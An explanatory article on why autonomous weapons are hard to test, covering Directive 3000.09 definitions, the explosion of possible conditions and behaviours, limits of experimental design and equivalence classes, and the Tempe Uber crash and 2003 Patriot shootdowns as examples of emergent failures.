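# Testing autonomous weapons: too many possible behaviours, and how to decide which are acceptable

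## Autonomous weapons and how they are tested

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Simple ones have been in service for years, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs roam over wide areas and rely on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from training data instead of following hand-written rules. Before a military adopts any weapon, testers try it out and report where it works and where it fails. Their job is harder when the weapon picks its own targets, because they must judge a long series of choices as well as the hardware.

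The definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the policy in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. American testers take much of their vocabulary from its glossary.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) name the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper as early autonomous weapons. Both are radar-directed guns that warships carry against incoming missiles. Once the crew has switched such a gun to automatic, it can fire in response to a sensor reading with no further command. According to Kayser and Pletsch, these guns raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later designs because the gun stays in one position, its user is close by and can switch it off, and its target profile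 is little more than a projectile in the sky. These features also make testing easier because they limit what could set the gun off.

The Javelin, a shoulder-launched anti-tank missile, is semi-autonomous. The gunner finds a vehicle, locks the missile's infrared seeker on to it and fires. The missile then steers itself, but towards a target that a person chose. The Department of Defense also classes some missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that make it likely that the chosen targets are the only ones in the seeker's view.

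Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons differ in who selects the target. Under the directive's glossary, an operator selects a target only if they choose a single target or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Naming a model of tank is too general. A hypothetical uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks those it finds could fall into either class. It is working as a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator sends it against one column that a scout has reported. If the operator tells it to look for any tank of a given model inside a box on the map, it is autonomous, because no person has selected the tank it will hit. It remains autonomous even if someone watches the mission and can call off an attack.

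Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) criticised this line in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US government. They objected that it depends on how commanders mean to use a weapon and ignores what the weapon can do. The same aircraft can cross the line mid-mission, and a trial in which a human keeps intervening doesn't show how the aircraft performs alone. The study predates the 2023 reissue, but the new text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" engage. The definitions are still disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wrote that no one can agree on what the term means, and favoured an update.

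### One cycle of sensing, interpreting, choosing and acting

An autonomous weapon repeats a cycle between activation and attack. The best-known description of this cycle is the observe-orient-decide-act loop of Colonel John Boyd, an American military theorist. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adopts it for machines. One pass through the cycle in the invented aircraft might go as follows.

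An infrared camera records a frame, a satellite-navigation receiver gives the aircraft's position, an altimeter gives its height, and a radio receives any messages from the ground. Signal-processing software filters out noise and turns the readings into usable data. A detector then marks a warm patch in the frame. A classifier, typically a neural network trained on labelled pictures, scores the patch, for example 0.80 for a tank, 0.15 for a lorry and 0.05 for a tractor. A tracker matches the patch to one from earlier frames. The results go into a world model, the software's running record of where the aircraft is, what surrounds it, how much fuel remains and where the operator has forbidden attacks.

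Planning software now compares the available actions. If the designers set 0.90 as the minimum score for an attack, the planner rules out an attack and may select a pass at lower altitude, to get a better picture, instead of moving on. The flight computer sends commands to the actuators, here the motors that move the control surfaces and the throttle, and the aircraft descends. On another pass, the actuator might be a missile's release mechanism.

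The descent changes the camera's view, so one pass affects the input to the next. A mission consists of thousands of passes, and its whole sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The aircraft's behaviour is what an outside observer would see it do over time in a given situation.

Porter and colleagues use "decision" for any selection among alternatives, so "decide" and "choose" do not imply a mind here. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another IDA study, notes that such selections happen throughout the cycle. Before the planner runs, the software has already determined whether a signal shows an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are. If the aircraft flies straight past a tank, an observer cannot tell from the outside whether the camera, the classifier or the planner was at fault.

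### Who tests, and when

Verification checks a system against its written specification. Validation checks whether it meets the buyer's need, in the most realistic conditions available. The hypothetical aircraft could pass verification and fail validation. Its classifier might recognise 95 percent of the tanks in an agreed image library, as the contract requires, but miss most of the tanks that an enemy has covered with netting.

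Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing and repairing the weapon. Contractors and government engineers do it mainly to find faults and measure technical progress. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary military crews use a near-final weapon in conditions as close to combat as safety allows.

In the United States, the armed services are responsible for developmental and operational testing, along with verification and validation. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing, approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons the office oversees have met the standards. A Department of Defense directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before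 formal development and again before fielding.

*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) describes a sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests as the normal approach for any kind of system. The Department of Defense now wants those stages to overlap and to continue after a system enters service, partly because developers of software-heavy weapons may issue changes weekly or even daily.

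### Testing against fixed requirements

Testers check a conventional weapon against numerical requirements. An anti-tank missile, for example, might have to hit with nine shots out of ten, at up to two kilometres, in air between minus 20 and plus 40 degrees. Porter and colleagues describe the standard method, in which testers identify the tasks the weapon has to perform, pick measurable outcomes such as the probability of a hit, list the conditions likely to change those outcomes, and choose test points among them. Testers call the conditions factors and their values levels. Range, temperature and target speed at three levels each make 27 combinations. The testers fire the missile under some of these combinations and interpolate between the results. If it does well at 500 metres and at 2,000, they infer that it will do well at 1,200.

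Engineers can judge an aircraft safe without testing it in every condition because they know from physics which factors matter and roughly how. For instance, they use aerodynamics to predict the edges of the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. Test pilots fly near those edges, and engineers infer that the aircraft is safe between them.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, note that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety assurance. No test plan for a rifle checks whether it will fire on a passing ambulance, because that is the soldier's responsibility.

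The standard method also works for some automatic decisions, because few variables matter. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, which pump depending on how a reading from an easily understood sensor compares with a threshold. Engineers can try readings just below the threshold, just above it and at a few points beyond, and see most of what the device can do. Sparrow and colleagues expected exhaustive testing to become infeasible at some point as cars combined more sensors and used the same software for steering, acceleration and braking.

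Porter and colleagues compare a pressure mine with a robot sentry that shoots at enemies who come too close. Both operate without a human operator and perform much the same task. The mine doesn't need elaborate trials of how it selects targets, because anyone who knows its mechanism can infer that it will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The 2023 directive does not cover mines. The sentry selects targets by a process that its testers may not understand, and if they don't, it is unsafe to interpolate between test results to predict its behaviour in untested conditions.

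One example is a self-driving car that learned to drive on roads where a rise in the ground, such as a kerb, marks the edge. The car stays on the road in every test, so the testers conclude that it detects edges. On a mountain road, where the ground falls away at the edge, it drives off the cliff because it had been responding only to the rise. More tests on roads with kerbs would have made the testers more confident without revealing the error.

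### States, failures and unintended engagements

Directive 3000.09 defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For the invented aircraft, the simplest choice is its mode, which can be transit, search, track, attack or return. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which, so five modes give 25 cells. The designers would allow search to lead to track and track to attack, but block the step from transit to attack so that the aircraft cannot fire on its way to the area. If the state also includes whether the radio link is up and which of three fuel bands applies, there are 30 states and 900 cells. Even a complete matrix records only that the aircraft can go from track to attack, and a tester also needs to know what sort of object will make it do so.

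The Department of Defense defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability to perform as intended or designed. The listed causes include operator error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated. If an autonomous aircraft fires on an enemy's plywood tank, that counts as a failure even if every component worked to specification, and testers cannot dismiss it as bad luck.

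An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Whether the destruction of a particular lorry was an unintended engagement can depend on what the commander wanted, so a video of the strike will not always be enough to decide.

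The department also defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission ...". The definition rules out reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". If the designers of the invented aircraft raised the attack threshold from 0.90 to a score that the classifier never gives, the aircraft could fly a thousand missions without a wrongful strike, but it would never hit a tank and so would not meet its mission objectives. Testers have to count missed targets as well as wrongful strikes, and moving the threshold to reduce one will usually increase the other. The glossary gives no figure for "acceptable", and the directive assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

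### What could it do, and what is acceptable?

Someone testing the invented aircraft has two questions to answer. What could this system do? And which of those things are acceptable?

People in defence testing were asking both questions by March 2012, some months before the first version of the directive. In *Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation*, a presentation to an American defence-industry conference, Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner (2012) distinguished automated systems, which make prescribed decisions in predictable conditions, from autonomous ones, which adapt their decisions in unpredictable ways and conditions. They said that testing automated systems such as elevators was not the challenge. They wanted metrics and standards for whether a system achieves its objectives and whether it behaves appropriately.

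They saw little trouble in testing how a system executes an action, but called testing its perception "semi-tough" and testing its decisions "tough". They noted that testers have ground truth for perception, because they know whether the object in front of the camera is a tank, but have none for decisions.

From 2018, IDA researchers developed the questions of what an autonomous system could do and which of its behaviours are acceptable. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions combine in too many ways for anyone to test even a representative sample. Haugh and colleagues observed that specifications for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because they rely on an analogy with human behaviour.

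To judge whether behaviour is acceptable, Porter and colleagues said, testers should define an appropriate decision for each task in which the software decides, and select metrics for it. The probability of a hit or a kill is probably an adequate metric for a missile that flies at a target a person has specified, but Porter and colleagues did not think it would always be adequate for a system that interprets its own surroundings or sets its own goals. Five years later, the Department of Defense still listed the coverage of possible conditions among the main challenges, and said that requirements for autonomous behaviour were often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined".

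## Estimating how many behaviours are possible

To estimate what the hypothetical search aircraft could do, a tester can start by listing the conditions it might meet. The Department of Defense sorts these conditions into weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, and names about 25 in the first three groups alone. The table below includes 12 conditions, each with only four levels.

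| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear | rain | fog | snow |
| Light | midday | low sun | twilight | night |
| Terrain | desert | farmland | forest | town |
| Search altitude | 300 m | 600 m | 1,000 m | 2,000 m |
| Vehicle in view | tank | armoured personnel carrier | lorry | tractor |
| Vehicle movement | parked, engine cold | parked, engine warm | slow | fast |
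| Concealment | none | netting | trees | buildings |
| Decoys | none | plywood | inflatable | heated |
| Civilians nearby | none | 1 to 5 | 6 to 50 | over 50 |
| Friendly troops | none | over 2 km away | 500 m to 2 km | under 500 m |
| Satellite navigation | normal | weak | jammed | false signal |
| Radio link | normal | delayed | intermittent | lost |

A test condition combines one level from each row. With four levels in each of 12 rows, there are 4^12, or 16,777,216, possible test conditions. Running one test a minute, day and night, would take about 32 years. Real flights last far longer than a minute, so only simulation could keep up that pace. A thousand simulators running in parallel, each at that pace, would finish in about 12 days.

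This figure counts only the test set-ups that the table distinguishes. It treats drizzle and a cloudburst as the same weather, and it leaves out what the aircraft does in either. It also depends heavily on the number of factors and levels. A thirteenth factor would raise the testing time from 32 years to 128, and a fifth level for each of the original twelve would raise it to 464. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a tank cannot drive fast under a net pegged to the ground, but excluding that pair of levels removes only one combination in sixteen and leaves 30 years of testing. The Department of Defense puts the number of possible conditions for an autonomous system at billions to trillions, which 15 to 20 such factors would produce.

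A longer table would still have gaps. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, argued that engineers cannot conceive of many of the conditions an autonomous system will meet, and lack adequate language to describe some of those they can conceive of. One of their examples, which few testers would have put in the table, is a factory delivery vehicle that has to stop because a worker has dropped a contact lens, which the vehicle cannot see.

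### Component modes, action sequences and images

The aircraft's own condition varies too. Suppose it has 20 components, including the cameras, altimeter, radio and motors, and each is nominal, degraded or failed. That gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Nearly any of them could occur in nearly any surroundings, so the tester can multiply the two counts to get about 6 × 10^16 cases. The thousand simulators that needed 12 days for the table of surroundings would now need 111 million years.

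Both counts describe a single moment, but a mission unfolds over time. If the planning software picks one of five actions every second (hold course, turn left, turn right, climb or descend), it makes 600 choices in ten minutes. The number of possible action sequences is 5^600, or about 10^419. This is an upper limit on the number of different behaviours an observer could see from the aircraft, given that time step and those five actions.

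Raw sensor input gives the largest number. Suppose the aircraft carries a small colour camera beside its infrared one, with a picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. One picture therefore contains 196,608 values, so this one sensor could deliver 256^196,608, or about 10^473,479, different inputs in a single frame.

Multiplying all four numbers together would count the same variety several times, because weather and terrain largely determine which pictures the camera takes, and the pictures influence which actions the planner selects.

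### Memory, feedback, learning and human partners

An anti-lock brake responds only to its current sensor reading, while the search aircraft also responds to what its software has stored. If its world model records whether the aircraft has searched each of 100 squares on the map, that record alone can take 2^100 forms, or about 10^30. The same image of a warm patch might prompt a second pass in an unsearched square and no response in a searched one. A tester who recreates the same tank, weather and altitude has therefore not repeated the test unless the memory matches too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI agents for military headquarters. An agent that retains information between runs can change its behaviour while its software version, and hence the official record of its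 configuration, stays the same.

The aircraft's actions affect what its camera sees next. Ten five-way choices in ten seconds allow 5^10, or nearly ten million, sequences of manoeuvres, each producing a different series of views. Testers cannot learn how the aircraft would fly a mission by playing it a recorded video, because the recording stops matching what the camera would see as soon as the aircraft turns where the original did not. The software also contains loops. Sparrow and colleagues listed recursion, feedback and parallel processing among the reasons engineers generally cannot follow such programs line by line.

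Some systems keep learning after they enter service. This is not yet widespread, but the Department of Defense warns that test results for such a system are only a snapshot. Its guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, a barely perceptible change that could affect how it drives over any brown ground. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, drew on 45 papers, a focus group and interviews with practitioners, and noted that the same input can give different results after a deployed system adapts. If the search aircraft learned from each week's flights, there would be 52 versions in a year, and the 12-factor table would grow to 872 million combinations of version and condition. Testers cannot test future versions in advance, so they have to predict what the system might become,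 which Haugh and colleagues called a new challenge for the profession.

A human operator can stop a bad attack, but also adds possibilities for the tester to consider. If the operator can approve, refuse, delay or fail to answer each request to attack, ten requests allow 4^10, or about a million, different sequences of replies. The operator's tiredness, training and trust in the machine also belong in the factor table. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, said that human-machine teaming enlarges both the state space and the set of factors, and asserted that real-time teaming needs a more sophisticated case for dependability than full autonomy does.

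### Why experimental design cannot guarantee coverage

Testers can learn a lot from a few tests, even when many conditions are possible, if they assume that the response has a simple form. Design of experiments, the standard statistical approach to choosing test conditions, relies on this assumption. If each factor in the table shifted the aircraft's performance by its own fixed amount, whatever the other factors were, the tester would have to estimate only 37 unknowns (one baseline and three shifts for each of the 12 factors), compared with 16.8 million possible combinations. If every pair of factors could also interact, there would be 631 unknowns.

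Sparrow and colleagues argued in 2018 that the state space of autonomous systems is too large, complex and nonlinear for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. A response is nonlinear if equal changes in the input do not produce equal changes in the output, and sudden jumps cause the most trouble. Suppose trials show the aircraft leaving a tractor alone from 600 metres and from 1,000 metres. From 800 metres, the angle might make the arm of the tractor's front loader resemble a gun barrel. The classifier's score for "tank" could then jump from 0.40 to 0.92, passing the 0.90 threshold for an attack. A smooth curve fitted to the results from the two tested altitudes would not predict this jump.

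Tate added that testers do not know all the factors, and suggested that some responses may be fractal, meaning that new irregularities appear however closely testers space the test points.

Neither work measured how often such jumps occur, so the argument rests on reasoning about how these systems are built. Under this argument, design of experiments can still be useful, but it can't provide guarantees. Tate warned against relying solely on it but listed it as a useful tool. The Department of Defense recommends it for learning more from each test, and advises testers to use the results of each round to plan the next.

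Random sampling does not require the assumption of smoothness. A pollster can estimate the opinion of a whole country from a thousand people, and the accuracy hardly depends on the country's population. A tester could likewise estimate a failure rate from randomly drawn missions, however many missions are possible. But the sample has to reflect how often the aircraft will meet each situation in service. Sparrow and colleagues expected those frequencies to be unknown for autonomous systems even without an adversary. An enemy who learns that the classifier makes more errors on tanks parked in barns will park more tanks there, which changes the frequencies.

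### Grouping situations into equivalence classes

One objection to the largest counts is that nearly everything they include is irrelevant. Most of the 10^419 action sequences are pointless zigzags. With the same five manoeuvres, a planner that chose an action every ten seconds instead of every second would have only about 10^42 possible sequences in the same ten minutes. Almost all of the 10^473,479 pictures are coloured speckle that no camera pointed at the ground would record. A camera taking 30 frames a second for ten years would produce fewer than ten billion pictures. Making one pixel slightly greener in a picture of a tank will also usually not change what the aircraft does.

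Software testers have a classical technique based on this observation, called equivalence class partitioning. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) defines it as dividing the possible inputs into subsets that are expected to produce uniform behaviour. Testers then try a few inputs from each subset and assume the rest behave the same way.

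This works well when the program contains explicit conditions. Suppose the aircraft turns for home if its fuel is below 20 percent or the radio has been silent for over a minute, and lands at once if its fuel is below 10 percent. With 1,000 possible fuel readings and 1,000 possible lengths of silence, there are a million inputs, but the rules contain only three conditions. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) gives a general limit of 2^n classes for n conditions, which is eight here. Two of the eight are empty because fuel cannot be below 10 percent without also being below 20, so six classes replace the million inputs. A program can find the classes by working through the conditions one at a time and dropping combinations that contradict each other. Engineers can also recover classes from old compiled code that has no documentation. For software of this kind, a huge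 state space need not be an obstacle, and mathematical proofs can sometimes cover all of it.

Engineering knowledge can also justify classes. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects movement from the change in frequency of the returning signal. Fast-moving targets stand out from the ground, slow ones are easy to confuse with wind-blown objects, and stationary ones may be indistinguishable from their background. A tester can group targets by speed because the physics explains why slower ones are harder to detect. Similarly, a tester who assumes that no more than two of the aircraft's 20 components will depart from nominal at once needs to consider only 801 combinations instead of 3.5 billion. This reduction is justified if components fail independently, but a cold night can degrade the battery, the motors and a camera together.

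### Classifiers that flip on small changes

The inputs to the rule that permits an attack are easy to group. The rule might require a tank score of at least 0.90, a position outside every forbidden zone and no order to abort. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight classes. But the score comes from a neural network, so the tester also needs to know which pictures will score at least 0.90.

The units in a neural network can act like branching conditions. In a common design, each unit passes a signal on or outputs zero, depending on its input. A small network with 1,000 such units has up to 2^1,000, or about 10^301, patterns of active and inactive units, so the limit that gave eight classes for the attack rule is too large to be useful here. The patterns also need not match categories that make sense to people, such as fog or netting. Sparrow and colleagues noted that for many autonomous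 systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy and which are hard, as physics does for the radar.

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe learned models as brittle to small disturbances in their input, from sensor noise or deliberate attack. If a slight change to a picture can change the model's label from "tractor" to "tank", two pictures that look alike to the tester may belong to different classes.

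However, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports tests of four detectors on everyday photographs with increasing artificial damage. For most types of damage, average performance fell steadily as the damage grew worse. *REOBench* (2025) shows that in overhead images, the effect on performance depends on the type of change. One model's detection score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 62.3 on clean images to 59.3 in haze, and to 51.6 when the images changed in scale, as they do when an aircraft changes altitude.

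These are averages over many images, and an average can stay steady while results on individual images vary erratically. Suppose a detector handles 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly in clear air and 850 in haze. Haze may have made it fail on 80 pictures it had handled correctly and succeed on 30 it had got wrong. The tester can reasonably conclude that haze does modest harm overall, but can't infer from one successful test in haze that the detector will handle the next hazy picture correctly. Data for the conditions that matter may also be scarce. According to *AegisBench* (2026), earlier detectors for finding people from the air achieved strong accuracy in calm, clear conditions, and researchers have only recently become active in testing robustness on drone imagery.

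*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) treats equivalence classes as provisional. Experts propose categories, such as day or night and vehicle ahead or no vehicle ahead, and two test images belong to the same class if they match in every category. Engineers keep a class as long as all its tests get the same verdict when they compare the detector's output with the truth. For example, the detector might miss a white trailer in heavy snow after finding every earlier vehicle in the same class. If the detector is faulty, the engineers repair it. If they judge that it works as built and the class was too coarse, they split the class, for instance by separating white vehicles from others or by adding a category for snow.

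Splitting one level of one factor in the aircraft's table raises the count from 16.8 million to 21 million, and adding a factor with two levels doubles it. Cheng and Yan remark that a system can easily have 50 categories, and even with two values each, one test per class would take 2^50 tests, about 10^15. They turn instead to covering smaller groups of categories at a time, the idea behind covering arrays. Under their definition, a class with only one test in it can never show an inconsistency, so a tester who tried every combination in the table exactly once would learn nothing about whether its 16.8 million cells are genuine classes.

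Engineers may become able to compute a classifier's classes instead of guessing them. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which concerns driverless freight trains, describes a numerical method for approximating the classes of an image-recognition network. It also describes a statistical test to deal with classes that the engineers have missed. The test is based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every type at least once. The average is about 7,500 draws for 1,000 equally common types, and much higher if some types are rare. The method covers how a network sorts single images, but the search aircraft's tracker and planner act on a series of images, so pictures from the same class could still lead to different missions.

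### Similar actions with different consequences

Grouping behaviours into classes can fail even for a perfectly predictable system if the classes ignore consequences. Richard and colleagues imagine a headquarters agent that proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins, leaving the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who groups actions by type would put them in one class and might sample only the harmless one. The example is hypothetical and concerns agents that can generate new combinations of orders, but the same problem can arise whenever labels leave out consequences, as they do in the search aircraft's factor table.

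Two attacks on a lone tank in open farmland, in clear weather at midday, with three civilians nearby, fall in the same cell of the table if the other factors also match. But the civilians might be working in a field 900 metres away in one case and standing beside the tank in the other. Even if the aircraft detects, classifies and fires in the same way both times, the tester would be wrong to assume that the first result applies to the second. Adding the distance between the target and the nearest civilian as a thirteenth factor would separate the two cases, but it would multiply the number of combinations by four. To set its levels, the tester would need to know how far the blast reaches and how much risk to bystanders the commander may accept.

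## Finding interactions between sensors, software and actuators

Testers also need to find failures that can occur when every component meets its own specification. The aircraft can still attack the wrong vehicle because of the way its components affect one another. Engineers call such behaviour emergent. *Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020), a paper on testing driverless cars in simulation, defines it as behaviour that depends on the relationships between a system's parts and that nobody can predict by examining the parts separately. According to *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010), traditional test programmes check how a system interacts with others only at a basic level, and only for interactions that the testers expect.

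Timing often causes trouble. Suppose the search aircraft's software needs 0.4 seconds to process a picture, while the navigation receiver reports its position almost at once. If the software pairs each finished picture with the newest position, an aircraft flying at 40 metres a second will misplace every vehicle by 16 metres, even though the camera and the receiver would both pass their accuracy tests.

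An error in one sensor can affect every component that uses its data. An altimeter reading 10 percent too high does little harm to an aircraft cruising at 600 metres. But if the software also uses the altitude to estimate a vehicle's length, it will measure a 5.5-metre tractor as 6.05 metres long, and the tractor will pass a check that rejects anything shorter than 6 metres.

The aircraft's actions can degrade its own sensing. If it descends to get a clearer image, the ground crosses the frame faster and the picture blurs. The classifier's score then falls, so the planner commands another descent.

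A change of mode can remove a protection that testers have already checked. In search mode the camera covers a wide area, and testers confirm that the software detects people near a vehicle. In attack mode the camera zooms in on the target, so someone walking towards it stays outside the frame.

One team's workaround can also make another team's assumption false. Suppose the classifier's label flickers between tank and lorry, so the tracker's engineers make the tracker keep the last confident score for two seconds. The planner's engineers, who don't know this, assume that every score is new.

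### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and published its report in 2019.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
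|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

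The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For instance, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Those positions would have shown the woman moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane, but the label kept changing before the software could predict that she would cross. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign.

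The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had programmed it to then withhold braking for one second, to allow time to verify the hazard, calculate another path or let the human operator take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within set limits. It could not, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

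The limits made the delay worse. They capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking allowed. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, ignoring any lag in the brakes, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour if it had begun braking as soon as it recognised the emergency. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 miles per hour.

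The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car's own emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

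The driving software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The software relied on the operator to respond to emergencies it would not handle, but it did not alert her when the one-second delay began. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

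### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

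A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a board of inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began to descend. The criteria also treated the lack of a reply from an identification transponder as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it.

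The battery could check for an encrypted reply, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. Much of the battery's radio equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the board suspected that the resulting poor communications had made the codes harder to obtain. Loading the codes might not have saved the Tornado if its transponder had lost all power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

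US Central Command ran its own investigation and gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, Central Command concluded that a transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed on both points. But a tester who investigated only the transponder would leave the broad criteria, the missing codes and the short decision time uncorrected.

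A Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 in April, after commanders had tried to prevent another mistake. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what they changed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's study of the human factors in the shootdowns. Commanders put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had checked again. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18.

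Accounts of the false track differ. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. Postol hypothesised in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking one aircraft could create a ghost target. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents.

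Interference had caused false alarms in Patriot units before. According to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US defence history of the 1991 Gulf War, the signals came from radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars. Software changes and makeshift shrouds on the backs of the Patriot radars eventually solved the problem.

### How often interactions cause harm

Accident reports can explain how an interaction caused harm, but they are poor evidence of how often interactions occur. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units in the 2003 campaign, so the batteries may have had friendly aircraft in view millions of times. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft are extremely rare against that total, but Hawley points out that they made up nearly one in five of Patriot's 11 engagements. Neither rate includes the times when the computer misclassified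 an aircraft and nobody fired. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of such close calls in 1991.

Similarly, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A list of crashes omits every occasion when the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions but the pedestrian was not in the car's path.

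Testers can find some of these harmless cases by searching the logs for the mechanism instead of the outcome, such as every change of label that erased an object's history. This works only for mechanisms they already know about, so they have to start from the design to find others.

### Mapping the connections and analysing a control loop

Testers begin by mapping the data and commands that pass between components. For each connection, they record what passes along it, how old the information may be when the receiving component uses it, what happens if nothing arrives, and which other components rely on the same data. The aircraft's 20 components can form 190 pairs, and some components affect each other without a wire between them. For example, a motor can shake a camera, and on the Tempe car, Uber's radars and the Volvo's own could interfere with each other.

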